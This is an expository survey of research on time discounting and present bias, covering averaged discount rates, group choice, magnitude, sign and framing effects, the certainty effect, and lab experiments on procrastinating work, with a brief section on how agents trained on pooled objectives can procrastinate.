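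A similar calculation for ordinary people shows that the average of many people's valuations can be far from the valuation of an average person. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, used survey answers on patience and risk from 79,273 people in 76 countries to calculate, for each person, the present cost of the damage from one more tonne of carbon. The mean was 30.5 dollars, but the cost for someone with average preferences was 5.4 dollars. A patient minority pulled the mean well above the median of 7 dollars.

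None of these economists has to assume that people are biased toward the present. They propose declining discount rates as a way to combine opinions about the distant future, so those rates are not evidence about why someone takes 100 dollars today rather than a larger sum later.

### Groups that have to choose together

Averaging over people can produce misleading curves, but it can also produce real choices when people decide together. Jackson and Yariv imagine a household of two, Constantine and Patience, with daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, who choose whatever gives them the greatest total utility. Ten units of utility for each today make a total of 20, while 15 units each tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8), or 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum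 of this kind is present-biased if it gives positive weight to at least two people with different discount factors.

Giving the household a single discount factor between those of its members does not solve the problem. Suppose one person cares only about today, another does not discount at all, and a planner uses a daily factor of 0.5 on their behalf. A change in their shared consumption adds 1 unit today, takes away 6 tomorrow and adds 6 the day after. Both people gain 1 unit by their own discounting, but the planner calculates 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and rejects a change that both want. A theorem in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) shows more generally that if people's patience differs, a rule that respects unanimous wishes must either follow one person or be time-inconsistent. Voting has a different problem, because majorities can prefer one plan to a second, the second to a third and the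 third to the first.

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how people choose for such groups. Sixty participants each made 38 choices that set other people's pay. The experimenters used exchange rates instead of real delays, so a group member with a discount factor of 0.2 received a fifth as much for a token that stood for the next period. In one pair of choices, the payoffs in cents were as follows.

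| Option | Member with factor 0.2 | Member with factor 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens in period 1 | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens in period 2 | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 tokens in period 2 | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens in period 3 | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

More than a third of participants took the earlier tokens in the first choice and the later ones in the second, as someone who wants the largest total would. Someone who cares only about equal pay would take the earlier tokens both times. Across all choices of this type, 75 percent of participants were present-biased and only one participant was consistent. About a third acted as if they cared only about the total, and the others also gave some weight to equality. A personal taste for immediacy cannot explain the pattern, because participants in the main sessions saw only the payoffs and nobody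 had to wait for anything.

In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) reply that the experiment tests stationarity, not time consistency, because nobody returned to an earlier plan. They show that a group can keep its plans if each person's weight shrinks over time at her own discount rate. On the second day, Constantine would count for 0.5 and Patience for 0.8. The totals would again be 13 and 13.35, and the household would wait as planned.

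Millner and Heal use an example to argue that shrinking an impatient person's weight can be fair. Twin sisters, Ada and Bertha, inherit a fortune in equal shares. After ten years Ada has spent most of hers, while Bertha has saved. A planner who still gives the sisters equal weight would take money from Bertha and give it to Ada. Most people would probably say that Ada has already had her share. The argument is weaker for a country deciding how fast to pump its oil, since each generation decides afresh and has little reason to keep the last one's weights.

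### How many individuals are hyperbolic

Averaging over people cannot make one person reverse her own choice, so it does not explain why individual pigeons pecked a key to remove a later temptation, or why people chose fruit for next week and junk food on the day. The best way to check how much of the pattern averaging does explain is therefore to estimate discounting separately for each person. Jackson and Yariv call the evidence on individuals mixed.

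The share of people who remain hyperbolic depends heavily on the test. In Halevy's two experiments, 44 and 42 percent of students gave answers on a single day that violated stationarity, but these figures include errors and departures in both directions. Only a handful had the exact pattern that a fixed beta below 1 predicts. About a quarter of participants in rural Nigeria looked hyperbolic. In Nairobi, about six in ten of those who could get money immediately did, though noise alone would put the estimated beta below 1 for about half. Some people do seem to discount hyperbolically, though they may well be a minority when the reward is money.

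Averaging distorts the results even when people are truly hyperbolic. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) proves that if people have different values of k, the k that fits their average falls as the delay grows. For values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the fitted k starts at 0.02 and falls towards 0.0164.

Jackson and Yariv suggest that averaging might also happen within one person, who weighs several motives with different degrees of patience. This could explain an individual's reversals, but the present bias would then be real, because she would in fact choose differently when the reward was near. Which of her choices to respect would remain an open question.

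### Systems trained on pooled choices

A designer who adds up objectives with different discount rates can accidentally build an agent that procrastinates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an artificial agent that can work or play each day. Play earns 0.5 with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Working for ever is worth 3.00 in total, and playing for one day before working for ever is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing for ever, which is worth only 1.00. Pitis's remedy is to let the reward depend on what the agent has already done, so that repeated play is no longer worthwhile.

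Pitis assumes that the objectives are known. A value learner has to infer them, but it can run into the same problem if it fits one discount function to the average of many users' valuations. From the two people with yearly factors of 0.9 and 0.5, it could learn a beta of 0.92, although neither has any present bias. If it then removed this beta as an error, it would apply a yearly factor of about 0.757 to everyone. It would advise the patient person to take 100 dollars now over 130 in a year, even though the later payment is worth 117 dollars to her now. Comparing each user's own choices with and without a front-end delay would have shown that there was no bias to remove.

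## What amounts, losses and wording do to measured discount rates

People discount small sums more steeply than large ones and gains more steeply than losses, and their answers change when the same payments are described differently. These findings conflict with the assumption, made in most explanations of the hyperbolic pattern, that each person has one discount function, which sets the weight of any reward at a given delay. A person can consistently care about the size of a payment and whether she makes or receives it, because these are facts about what happens to her. But if she prefers one of two payments when a question gives their dates and the other when it gives their delays, no ranking of outcomes fits both answers.

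### Small sums and large ones

In one version of his 1981 survey, Thaler asked people to imagine that they had won some money and could take it now or wait. The typical respondent wanted 60 dollars in a year to give up 15 now, 350 to give up 250, and 4,000 to give up 3,000. These answers imply annual discount rates of 139, 34 and 29 percent. Economists call this fall in discount rates as amounts rise the magnitude effect, and it also appears with real money. Among the students Halevy paid in British Columbia, implied discount rates were 1.4 to 1.9 times as high for 10 dollars as for 100.

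George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec proposed in 1992 that the effect comes from how people value money, not from how they discount time. In their value function, doubling a large sum raises its value by a larger proportion than doubling a small one. On this reading, one discount factor can fit all three of Thaler's answers, and the respondent is equally patient about every sum. If a reward a year away has a weight of 0.75, then 60 dollars must be worth a third more to the respondent than 15, 350 a third more than 250, and 4,000 a third more than 3,000. These values are hard to believe, because someone who values 60 dollars only a third more than 15 should prefer 15 dollars for certain to a 70 percent chance of 60, at least if she values money the same way when she gambles.

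A fixed cost of receiving any later payment, like the 4 dollars that Benhabib and colleagues estimated, could also produce the magnitude effect, but it would cancel out if both payments were delayed. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2011) found only a small magnitude effect in a representative sample of Danish adults, and none once they included choices in which both payments were delayed. But other experimenters have found the effect with two delayed payments, so such a cost is unlikely to explain all of it.

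Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, attribute the effect to the cost of paying attention. They start from Gabaix and Laibson's model, in which a noisier forecast of a later reward means a higher k. A person can sharpen her forecast by thinking harder, and a larger reward is worth more thought. In their model,

k = 1/(s × r),

where r is the size of the reward and s measures how strongly effort responds to it. A reward ten times as large therefore has a tenth of the k. If we choose s so that 60 dollars in a year is worth 15 now, the model values 350 dollars in a year at 231 now, fairly close to the 250 that Thaler's respondents gave up. But it values 4,000 dollars at about 3,830, far above 3,000. The exact formula also rests on an assumption about how effort grows with the reward and shrinks with the delay, which Gershman and Bhui do not derive.

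Their account predicts that people will answer less erratically when the sums are larger. Gershman and Bhui reanalysed data from 1,382 people who each named the sum in one month that they would value as much as an immediate reward of between 20 and 2,000 dollars. Estimates of k varied less for the larger rewards, but this is weak evidence, because rates that are lower on average usually vary less too. Participants who had to justify their answers in two or three sentences discounted less than the others, mainly when the sums were small, as one would expect if people normally give small sums little thought. They may also have picked answers that were easier to defend.

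Gershman and Bhui's model predicted the choices of 1,284 Mexican students better than the beta-delta model and several hyperbolas did. In a new experiment with 221 people, a hyperbola whose k could vary freely with the amount did better than their model. If Gershman and Bhui are right, a steep discount on 15 dollars shows mainly that the person did not think 15 dollars worth much effort. Saving effort this way can be sensible, but it makes the discount weak evidence of how much she cares about next year.

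The magnitude effect also shrinks when questions give the return as a percentage rather than an amount of money. Read, Frederick and Scholten (2012), in *DRIFT*, asked 373 people whether they would take a sum now, either 700 or 70,000 dollars, or invest it for one or three years. Some participants saw what the investment would earn, such as 5,600 dollars, and others saw the interest rate, such as 8 percent. Raising the sum from 700 to 70,000 dollars increased the share of patient choices by 34 percentage points among people who saw dollars, but by only 16 points among those who saw the rate. In a second experiment, the increases were 35 and 12 points. Anvari, Verdes and Marchiori, in *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task*, also found a weaker effect when questions used percentages. A value function cannot explain these differences, because the sums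 and dates were the same under both wordings, but it could still explain the remaining effect.

### Paying later

Thaler also asked people to imagine a traffic fine that they could pay now or later. The typical respondent would pay 20 dollars in a year instead of 15 dollars now, and 270 dollars in a year instead of 250 now. The implied annual rates are 29 and 8 percent, compared with 139 and 34 percent for winnings of the same size. This difference between gains and losses is called the sign effect. Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues found it in two surveys with every method they tried (*How to measure time preferences*, 2013). The median k for losses was about a tenth to two-fifths of the median k for gains.

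Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, cannot by itself produce the sign effect in a discounting model. If every loss hurts twice as much, paying now and paying later both become twice as bad, so their ranking stays the same. To explain the effect, Loewenstein and Prelec assumed that the value of a loss grows proportionally faster with its size than the value of a gain does.

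People may also dread a future payment or dislike being in debt. Suppose a woman considers 350 dollars in a year as good as 250 now. If she discounts payments she makes at the same rate, paying 270 dollars in a year is only as bad as paying 193 now, so she should prefer it to paying a 250-dollar fine now. She will be indifferent, as Thaler's typical respondent was, if owing the fine for a year bothers her as much as losing another 57 dollars now. Her discount function is then the same for gains and losses, and she has a separate, understandable wish to be rid of the fine.

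Dread can explain choices that discounting alone cannot. *Temporal Discounting of Losses* notes that almost everyone would rather receive 5 dollars today than in a year, but that some people would also rather lose 5 dollars today. Someone who only discounted the future would choose to lose the money later. In the San Diego experiment with bank transfers, few of the students who owed money put off the whole payment when waiting was free. Some may have wanted to avoid having to remember it.

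Studies disagree on how the size of a loss affects discounting. Thaler's respondents discounted the small fine more steeply than the large one, but Hardisty and colleagues cite later work in which people were keener to postpone large losses than small ones. Gershman and Bhui acknowledge that their model cannot explain the later finding. In their model, a delayed loss seems smaller because people picture it vaguely. They should picture a large loss more clearly, so they have less reason to postpone it.

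Part of the sign effect may be an artifact of the questions. Respondents may assume that paying a fine late brings further penalties, even if the question doesn't include any. Most of the evidence comes from hypothetical choices, because researchers can't easily collect money from participants a year later. Whether people see an outcome as a loss can also depend on what the question leads them to expect.

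### The same payments in other words

In a 1988 study by Loewenstein, people who expected to get a video recorder in a year would pay an average of 54 dollars to have it at once, while people who expected it at once wanted 126 dollars to wait a year. Scholten and Read's *Time and Outcome Framing in Intertemporal Tradeoffs* illustrates this delay-speedup asymmetry with money. A person who is due 100 dollars today may need 200 to wait a year, but if she is told she is due 200 dollars in a year, she will typically refuse to give up half of it to be paid today. With bills, people who are due to pay today will offer little extra to pay later, while those due to pay later want a large reduction to pay today. Whether they are receiving or paying, people tend to prefer the timing that the question describes as the plan.

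Loewenstein and Prelec explained the asymmetry by saying that going without an expected receipt feels like a loss. Scholten and Read proposed that an unexpected wait feels like a loss of time, and this version predicted answers better. On either account, the answer depends on an expectation that the question creates. Outside the laboratory, people can have good reason to mind a delay, as when someone has promised today's 100 dollars to her landlord. But a person who reads in a survey that she is "entitled" to a payment has made no plans for it.

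The date-delay effect is even harder to justify. Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005), in *Four Score and Seven Years from Now*, found that people discount a payment much less when a question gives its date, such as 17 October, than when it gives the corresponding delay, such as six months. Dates also made the discount function markedly less hyperbolic. In a working paper with the same title, Read, Orsel and colleagues (2004) reported four experiments, using both choices and stated amounts, in which the hyperbolic pattern appeared only when questions gave delays. Bröder and Krauß found that a wait feels shorter when it is described by its end date. This may explain the effect, but it doesn't make it a preference about when to be paid. We also can't tell from the choices which wording brings a person closer to what she wants.

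The second *DRIFT* experiment even reversed the hyperbolic pattern. The table shows the percentage of patient choices when people could take 700 dollars now or invest it.

| What the question stated | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra dollars earned | 23 | 20 | 30 |
| Annual interest rate | 50 | 43 | 39 |

At 10 percent interest, 100 dollars grows to 110 in one year and 133 in three. The wait triples but the interest more than triples, so people who look at dollars may find the longer investment more attractive. People who look at the rate see the same 10 percent for a longer wait. The rate is easier to compare with a bank's offer but doesn't show how much money compound interest adds over ten years, so neither group had all the information it needed to choose well. The sooner payment was always immediate, so the reversal is about the length of the wait and doesn't show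 whether people give extra weight to the present.

*Tradeoffs Between Sequences* (Read and Scholten, 2012) discusses a finding by Eran Magen, Carol Dweck and James Gross that people become more patient when each option states its zero payments, as in "$10 today and $0 in 2 months". Effects like this one should most worry someone who infers values from choices, because a person's answers to the two versions conflict even though the added words give no new information and the payments are the same.

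### Choosing an option or stating an amount

The method of asking can also double or halve a measured discount rate. In Hardisty and colleagues' surveys, some people stated a later amount that would match 300 dollars now, while others chose between 300 dollars now and various later sums. The choices came either in a fixed list or in a sequence that adapted to earlier answers. The table gives the median k per year, using the first method each person completed.

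| Survey and outcome | Stated amount | Fixed list | Adaptive choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, gains | 0.75 | 1.59 | 2.55 |
| First survey, losses | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Second survey, gains | 1.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Second survey, losses | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

For gains, choosing between options produced higher discount rates than stating an amount in the first survey, but lower rates in the second. Hardisty and colleagues think the range of options caused this reversal. The later sums went up to $85,000 in the first survey but only about $10,000 in the second, and people may have taken the range as a hint about what a reasonable person would demand. In the first survey, people also stated higher amounts if they had made the choices first. The two surveys drew on different groups of people, which could explain some of the difference between their results, but not this effect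 of order.

These results make it risky to treat any one number as a person's discount rate, but comparisons between people are more trustworthy. In the first survey, people who were impatient by one method tended to be impatient by the other, with a correlation of 0.52. In the second, the average correlation with 19 outcomes, including smoking, saving and credit card debt, was about 0.18 for rates from choices and about 0.10 for rates from stated amounts. Both correlations are small. But everyone who used a given method saw the same kind of question, so the wording cannot explain why people who looked more impatient were also more likely to smoke or carry debt.

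## Whether people are drawn to the immediate or to the certain

When a person chooses between 100 dollars now and a larger sum next month, the 100 dollars is both the earlier payment and the only certain one, because something could go wrong within a month. If she likes sure things, she will seem to prefer immediate ones. This explanation assumes that people overreact to the risk, whereas discounting for an unknown hazard rate is a sensible way to weigh it.

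### The certainty effect

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that violate expected utility theory, the standard rule that people weight the usefulness of each outcome by its probability. *Temptation* gives a simple example. A person first chooses between 3 dollars for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4 dollars, and then between a 50 percent chance of 3 dollars and a 40 percent chance of 4. The second choice halves both probabilities. Under the theory, this cannot change which option is better, so she should choose the same sum both times. Many people instead take the sure 3 dollars in the first choice and the chance of 4 in the second. This extra weight on sure outcomes is called the certainty effect.

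These gambles become choices about time if every promise has a 20 percent chance of failing each day. Three dollars in three days arrives with a probability of 0.51, and 4 dollars in four days with a probability of 0.41. Someone who shows the certainty effect will take 3 dollars now over 4 tomorrow, but plan to wait for the 4 when both payments are three days further off. Her preference reverses even though she has no taste for immediacy and knows that the daily risk is constant.

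In 2008 Halevy built a discount function on this idea. As Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2020), in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, write it,

D(t) = delta^t × g((1 − r)^t),

where r is a constant hazard rate and (1 − r)^t is the chance that a reward survives until it is due. The function g turns this chance into the weight that the person actually gives it, leaving probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged. Without any distortion, the discount function is exponential.

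Suppose r is 1 percent a week, delta is 1, and g multiplies every probability below 1 by 0.9. The person values 110 dollars in four weeks at 0.9 × 0.99^4 × 110, or 95.1, so she takes 100 dollars now. If both payments are delayed by 26 weeks, the 100 is worth 69.3 to her and the 110 is worth 73.2, so she plans to wait. A present-biased person with a beta of 0.9 and a delta of 0.99 would assign the same values.

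She will also break her plan. In July the 100 dollars is immediate and certain again, so she takes it, unless she allows for the risk she has already survived. If she foresees this, she has a reason to commit herself in advance. Someone who sensibly discounts for an unknown hazard keeps her plans, so she has no such reason.

A researcher can tell the two explanations apart by making the immediate payment uncertain too, for example by making each payment also depend on a coin toss.

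| Person | 100 now | 110 in 4 weeks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased, no coin toss | 100 | 95.1 | 100 now |
| Drawn to certainty, no coin toss | 100 | 95.1 | 100 now |
| Present-biased, coin toss | 50 | 47.5 | 100 now |
| Drawn to certainty, coin toss | 45 | 47.5 | 110 later |

The coin toss halves the value of both payments for the present-biased person, so she still chooses the immediate one. It would also halve both values for someone who weighs an unknown hazard correctly, so her choice wouldn't change either. Only the person drawn to certainty switches to the later payment.

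### Making both payments risky

Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma ran this test in 1995 with hypothetical sums in Dutch guilders. Six groups each faced one choice between 100 guilders and 110 guilders four weeks later. The table shows the percentage who chose the 100.

| Chance of receiving the chosen payment | 100 now or 110 in 4 weeks | 100 in 26 weeks or 110 in 30 weeks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
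| 100 percent | 82 | 37 | 45 points |
| 90 percent | 54 | 25 | 29 points |
| 50 percent | 39 | 33 | 6 points |

The preference reversal almost disappeared when the rewards had only a 50% chance of being paid. A fixed beta cannot explain this, and neither can the magnitude effect, which is people's usual tendency to discount smaller rewards more steeply. A 50% chance of 100 guilders is worth less than a certain 100 guilders, so the magnitude effect should have made people less patient.

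The middle row fits poorly with the simplest version of Halevy's model. If people only mark down whatever is uncertain, a 10 percent risk should eliminate the reversal as completely as a 50 percent risk, but it removed only about a third of the difference. A smoother distortion of probabilities fits better, with people most sensitive to changes near certainty and gradually less sensitive further away. Another possibility is that people pay less attention to the dates when they also read about a probability.

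Bethany Weber and Gretchen Chapman confirmed the main result in 2005, again with hypothetical money. They also tested whether delay weakens the certainty effect. Chakraborty and colleagues summarize the two studies as showing that risk almost eliminates present bias and that delay almost eliminates the certainty effect. One would expect the second result if people don't regard any delayed payment as truly sure. Manel Baucells and Franz Heukamp also found that risk weakens present bias. Their study used real payments, but they paid out on only 3 of 3,757 decisions.

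### How closely the two effects are linked

If people discount as in Halevy's model, the certainty effect produces present bias. Whether present bias also reveals a certainty effect took economists longer to settle. A person is more impatient about the first k weeks than about k weeks that start after a delay of t if

D(0)/D(k) > D(t)/D(t + k).

Delta cancels out. If p is the chance that a reward survives k weeks and q the chance that it survives t weeks, what remains is

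g(pq) > g(p) × g(q),

which is also the condition for the certainty effect. In the example above, the left side is 0.9pq and the right side is 0.81pq.

Halevy originally claimed that declining impatience was equivalent to the broader common ratio effect, in which people grow more willing to gamble as both probabilities shrink, even if neither option was certain to begin with. Saito's 2011 comment, *Strotz Meets Allais*, gave a counterexample and argued that declining impatience was equivalent to the certainty effect instead. A later reply and correction, also titled *Strotz meets Allais*, showed that this equivalence could fail too.

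Both claims were flawed because they defined declining impatience by comparing only waits of a single period. Suppose someone wants 10 percent more to wait through the first week, 1 percent more for the second, and 9 percent more for each of the next two. She is most impatient about the first week, but when the wait is two weeks long she is more impatient about the later pair, wanting 19 percent for it and only 11 percent for the first. Chakraborty and colleagues restored the link by requiring the comparison to hold for waits of every length. They assume that people's choices about time follow from their attitudes to risk, so their proofs do not establish that a particular person's present bias comes from a love of certainty.

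*RISK IN TIME* argues that an uncertain future and distorted probabilities together explain both present bias and the way people's tolerance of risk changes with delay.

### Sure payments that are not immediate

If people are drawn to certainty itself, they should be drawn to it even when no payment is immediate. Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, asked 80 students in San Diego to divide budgets of up to 20 dollars between a payment in one week and a second payment four or eight weeks later. At the end of the session, rolls of a ten-sided die determined whether each payment would be sent.

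Under expected utility, the chances of receiving the sooner and later payments should affect choices only through their ratio. But when the sooner payment was certain and the later one had an 80 percent chance, students put 15 percentage points more of their budget into the sooner payment than when the chances were 50 and 40 percent, which is the same ratio. When the later payment was the certain one, they shifted 16 points towards it. Immediacy cannot explain either shift, and the second goes against impatience.

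The students also divided their money differently when both payments were sure than when each had a 50 percent chance of being paid. With a four-week gap and no interest, they allocated an average of about $15.90 to the sooner date if both payments were sure and $12.50 if both were risky. At the highest interest rate, they allocated less to the sooner date if both were sure (about $1.20) than if both were risky (about $3.50). Andreoni and Sprenger argue that this rules out Halevy's model, in which a distortion of probabilities should shift the sooner amount in the same direction at every interest rate. They conclude that people value sure and risky money by different standards, and that this may be the source of present bias.

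The main criticism is that the students had a reason to hedge. When each payment had a 50 percent chance of being made, a student who put everything on one date had a 50 percent chance of getting nothing beyond her participation fee. Because a separate roll decided each payment, she could cut that chance to 25 percent by splitting the money between the dates. When both payments were sure, there was no risk to spread. Hedging could also explain the two shifts towards a sure payment, since a student who put everything on it was certain to be paid.

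Two comments published in 2015 under the same title support this criticism. Cheung (2015) found that the effect vanished with price lists, which don't allow people to split a budget, and fell by half when a single lottery decided both payments. Epper and Fehr-Duda (2015) showed that distorted probabilities can explain the original results after all, if people care about the risk to their combined earnings. Andreoni, Feldman and Sprenger (2017) point out in *A Stream of Prospects or a Prospect of Streams* that whether people evaluate the risk or the timing first makes no difference under expected utility, but does in models that depart from it. Schmidt argues in *Risk Preferences may be Time Preferences* that the choices fit even ordinary expected utility once one distinguishes income from consumption. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people value certainty for its own sake.

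### When a choice is sure to count

All these studies used money. Lucas Reddinger tested the idea with work in *Temptation*, using an online job marketplace. Workers counted the zeros in strings of 16 digits, for about thirty to fifty minutes in all. On a Monday they divided 360 of these tasks between that Wednesday and the Wednesday after. On the first Wednesday, with the work about to start, they divided them again. A present-biased worker will shift tasks to the following week in the second division.

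Like most experimenters, Reddinger had one group of workers make many choices and then randomly drew one to count. On both Monday and Wednesday, these workers chose how to divide tasks between two dates at five exchange rates, so each of their ten choices had a 10 percent chance of counting. Other workers knew which rate would count, or learned before choosing on Wednesday whether one of that day's choices would count, or both. At the rate that Reddinger fixed, each task done in the second week replaced 1.25 tasks in the first, so putting everything off reduced the load from 360 tasks to 288. That saving was the same on both days, so it cannot explain a change in workers' choices between Monday and Wednesday.

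| What workers knew on Wednesday | Chance that the choice counts | Estimated beta | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the rate nor the day | 10 percent | 0.895 | 0.058 |
| The day only | 20 percent | 0.775 | 0.128 |
| The rate only | 50 percent | 0.336 | 0.213 |
| Both | 100 percent | 0.281 | 0.190 |

The difference between the first and last rows is very large and unlikely to be due to chance. The workers being busier on Wednesday than they had expected probably doesn't explain it either, because that should have affected all four groups. If Reddinger is right, the usual practice of paying for one randomly drawn choice hides much of people's present bias. Temptation in ordinary life, where choices nearly always count, would then be stronger than most experiments suggest.

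The exact figure of 0.281 is less reliable. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.65. It also depends on how quickly extra work becomes more tiresome, which Reddinger could estimate only from the 10 percent group. Reddinger estimated this as a power of 1.45. If the power were 1.2, the same shift of work would imply a beta of about 0.57.

The third row is harder to square with the certainty effect. Workers whose choice had only an even chance of counting were about as present-biased as those whose choice was sure to count. If certainty were what mattered, the big change should have come between 50 and 100 percent, but it came between 20 and 50. The two low estimates differ from the two high ones in that the workers knew the exchange rate. Perhaps people give in to temptation when they face one definite choice, and answer more dutifully when it is one of several that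 will probably never count. Reddinger leaves it to future research to determine which kind of risk matters.

Keren and Roelofsma found that the preference for immediate money almost disappeared when people had only a 50% chance of being paid. In this study, a 50% chance that the choice would count barely reduced the preference for postponing work. But the risks differed, because Keren and Roelofsma's participants might get nothing, while a worker whose Wednesday choice did not count still had to do the tasks she had chosen on Monday.

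The experiments also differ in what they imply about whether people take a random draw into account. Andreoni and Sprenger paid each student for one of 84 choices, so even their "sure" payments had only about a 1 percent chance of being made. Their conclusion depends on students having ignored that draw, while Reddinger's depends on workers having noticed theirs. Both may be true, since Reddinger displayed the odds beside each choice.

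### What this leaves of each explanation

The guilder experiment is hard to reconcile with a fixed taste for immediacy in choices about money, and just as hard to reconcile with the view that people weigh an unknown hazard correctly. The certainty effect is consistent with the experiment, but it predicts the same broken plans as a fixed beta. It therefore does no better at explaining why people who chose twice between sums of money switched to the later payment about as often as to the sooner one.

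Doubt is a more plausible cause of high discount rates over short delays if people mark down anything uncertain. Sensible caution could explain the typical one-month answer in Thaler's survey only if a quarter of promises failed within a month. Someone who marks down anything uncertain by a quarter would give the same answer with only the slightest doubt. But even after that markdown, 60 percent of promises would have to fail within a year to explain the typical one-year answer without further discounting.

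Immediacy still seems to matter in decisions about work. Reddinger's workers postponed tasks even when they could not be sure their choice would count, which a strict preference for certainty does not explain.

Whether taking the 100 dollars is a mistake also depends on which explanation is right. The person in the example who is drawn to certainty faces a 4 percent chance of losing the later payment. That makes the 110 dollars worth 105.7 on average, but she treats it as worth 95.1. If she accepts on reflection, as people often do with gambles, that a 4 percent risk should lower the payment's value by only about 4 percent, then waiting is the better choice by her own standards. A present-biased person could accept the same arithmetic and still want the money now.

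## Whether present bias appears for effort and consumption

Several economists besides Reddinger have tested present bias with work, and a few have used food, because the beta-delta model concerns when people enjoy or endure something, not when they receive money. Someone who transcribes text on Wednesday feels the effort that day, but she might spend 20 dollars received on Wednesday at any time. Present bias can even lead people to take money later. A woman who expects to overspend may want part of her pay locked away, and another may miss months of pension contributions because she keeps putting off the form.

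Work and food are also imperfect tests of present bias. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, point out that people can also shift effort between dates. A student who spends an extra half-hour on an experimenter's tasks may leave her laundry until next week, so her total effort that day hardly changes. Most snacks keep for weeks, so people can eat them later than they receive them. Some people also want to get unpleasant things over with, as most of the students in Bologna did when they had to listen to noise. All three tend to hide present bias, so an experiment that finds none is less informative than one that finds some.

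### Greek letters and Tetris

In *Working Over Time* (2013; journal version 2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger compared present bias for work and for money in the same people. They recruited 102 students at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week experiment. Students who completed every part received $100 in the last week, and the others received $10, so nobody could earn more by working sooner or later.

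The students did two jobs: copying rows of blurry Greek letters by clicking on an on-screen keyboard, and completing rows in the falling-block game Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute. In Week 1, the students divided tasks between a day in Week 2 and a day in Week 3. They could do up to 50 tasks of each job on the first day, and each task on the second day replaced between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks on the first, so postponing all 50 meant doing between 33 and 100 later. In Week 2, just before the first day's work began, they made the same choices again without seeing their earlier answers. A random draw then picked one of the 20 choices for them to carry out, with a 90 percent chance of picking one from Week 2.

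In Week 1, the 80 students in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the first day. In Week 2 they assigned 24.1, or 9 percent fewer. To turn this into a beta, Augenblick and colleagues assumed that the cost of doing n tasks grows as n to the power g. The students also did 10 compulsory tasks of each job every week, so the best division satisfies

((sooner tasks + 10) / (later tasks + 10))^(g − 1) = beta × D / R,

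where D is ordinary discounting over the week and R is the number of first-day tasks that each second-day task replaces. Beta drops out in Week 1, when both days lie in the future. The estimate of g was 1.59. If one task replaces one task and D is 1, a student with a beta of 0.888 will plan to do 25 tasks on each day, but will do only about 21.5 when the first day comes.

The students also divided sums of about 20 dollars between dates three or six weeks apart. They received any payment due that day immediately in cash, so a delay of a few hours could not have hidden a present bias.

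| Choice | Estimated beta | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Greek letters | 0.900 | 0.037 |
| Tetris | 0.877 | 0.036 |
| Both jobs | 0.888 | 0.033 |
| Money, three-week delays only | 0.988 | 0.009 |
| Money, all delays | 0.974 | 0.009 |

The difference between work and money is statistically significant, but the choices differed less than the betas suggest. When the sooner date was today, students moved an average of 54 cents to it, about 3 percent of what they could have taken. They put off about 5 percent of the 50 tasks.

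The betas differ more because each extra task is more tiring than the last, while each extra dollar is worth nearly as much as the one before. Even a modest present bias should therefore shift a lot of money. Suppose that, apart from any present bias, a student values anything three weeks away 6 percent less, and she can earn 11 percent by waiting. With a beta of 1 she waits, and with a beta of 0.888 she takes 18 dollars now. At the other four interest rates in the experiment, she makes the same choice with either beta. Present bias would therefore move an average of 3.60 dollars across the five rates, more than six times what the students moved. If choices about money reveal preferences at all, these students were much less present-biased about money than about work.

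The result for work also has a weak point, which is that the shift was smaller when the students repeated the procedure in Weeks 4 to 6. Augenblick and colleagues describe the results as very similar when they combine the two rounds, but the average shift falls from 2.5 tasks in the first round to 1.6 in the combined data. That implies a shift of only about 0.7 in the second round. Perhaps the students had learned what the Greek-letter task was like and planned better, in which case part of the first shift was a planning error.

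### Who chose to be bound

Before the second round, the students chose whether the draw should favour the choices they had made in advance or those they made on the day. When neither option cost anything, 47 of the 80 favoured the advance choices. About nine in ten took whichever option came with an extra 25 cents, so few had a strong preference.

Three weeks before choosing whether to commit, the 47 students who did so had put off an average of 3.6 tasks in the first round, compared with 0.9 for the 33 who did not. Their estimated beta was 0.835, compared with 0.965 for the others. Coin tosses could easily produce a 47-to-33 split, but not this link between commitment and earlier behavior. The link does depend on how the researchers measure present bias. A student's exact beta in the first round predicted whether she would commit, but whether that beta was below 0.99 did not. Present bias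 for money was not a statistically significant predictor of commitment.

The link counts against the idea that the students just had an unexpectedly busy day in Week 2, because students who changed their plans for that reason should have wanted to keep their options open.

### Other reasons to put work off

A student may put tasks off late in the evening because she has no time left to do them. Augenblick and colleagues recorded when participants made their choices. On average, participants had about eight hours left before midnight, and only 8 of the 80 ever had less than two hours.

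Fatigue is also an unlikely cause. The students did 10 tasks of each job before every set of choices, so they were about equally tired of the tasks when they planned in Week 1 and when they revised in Week 2.

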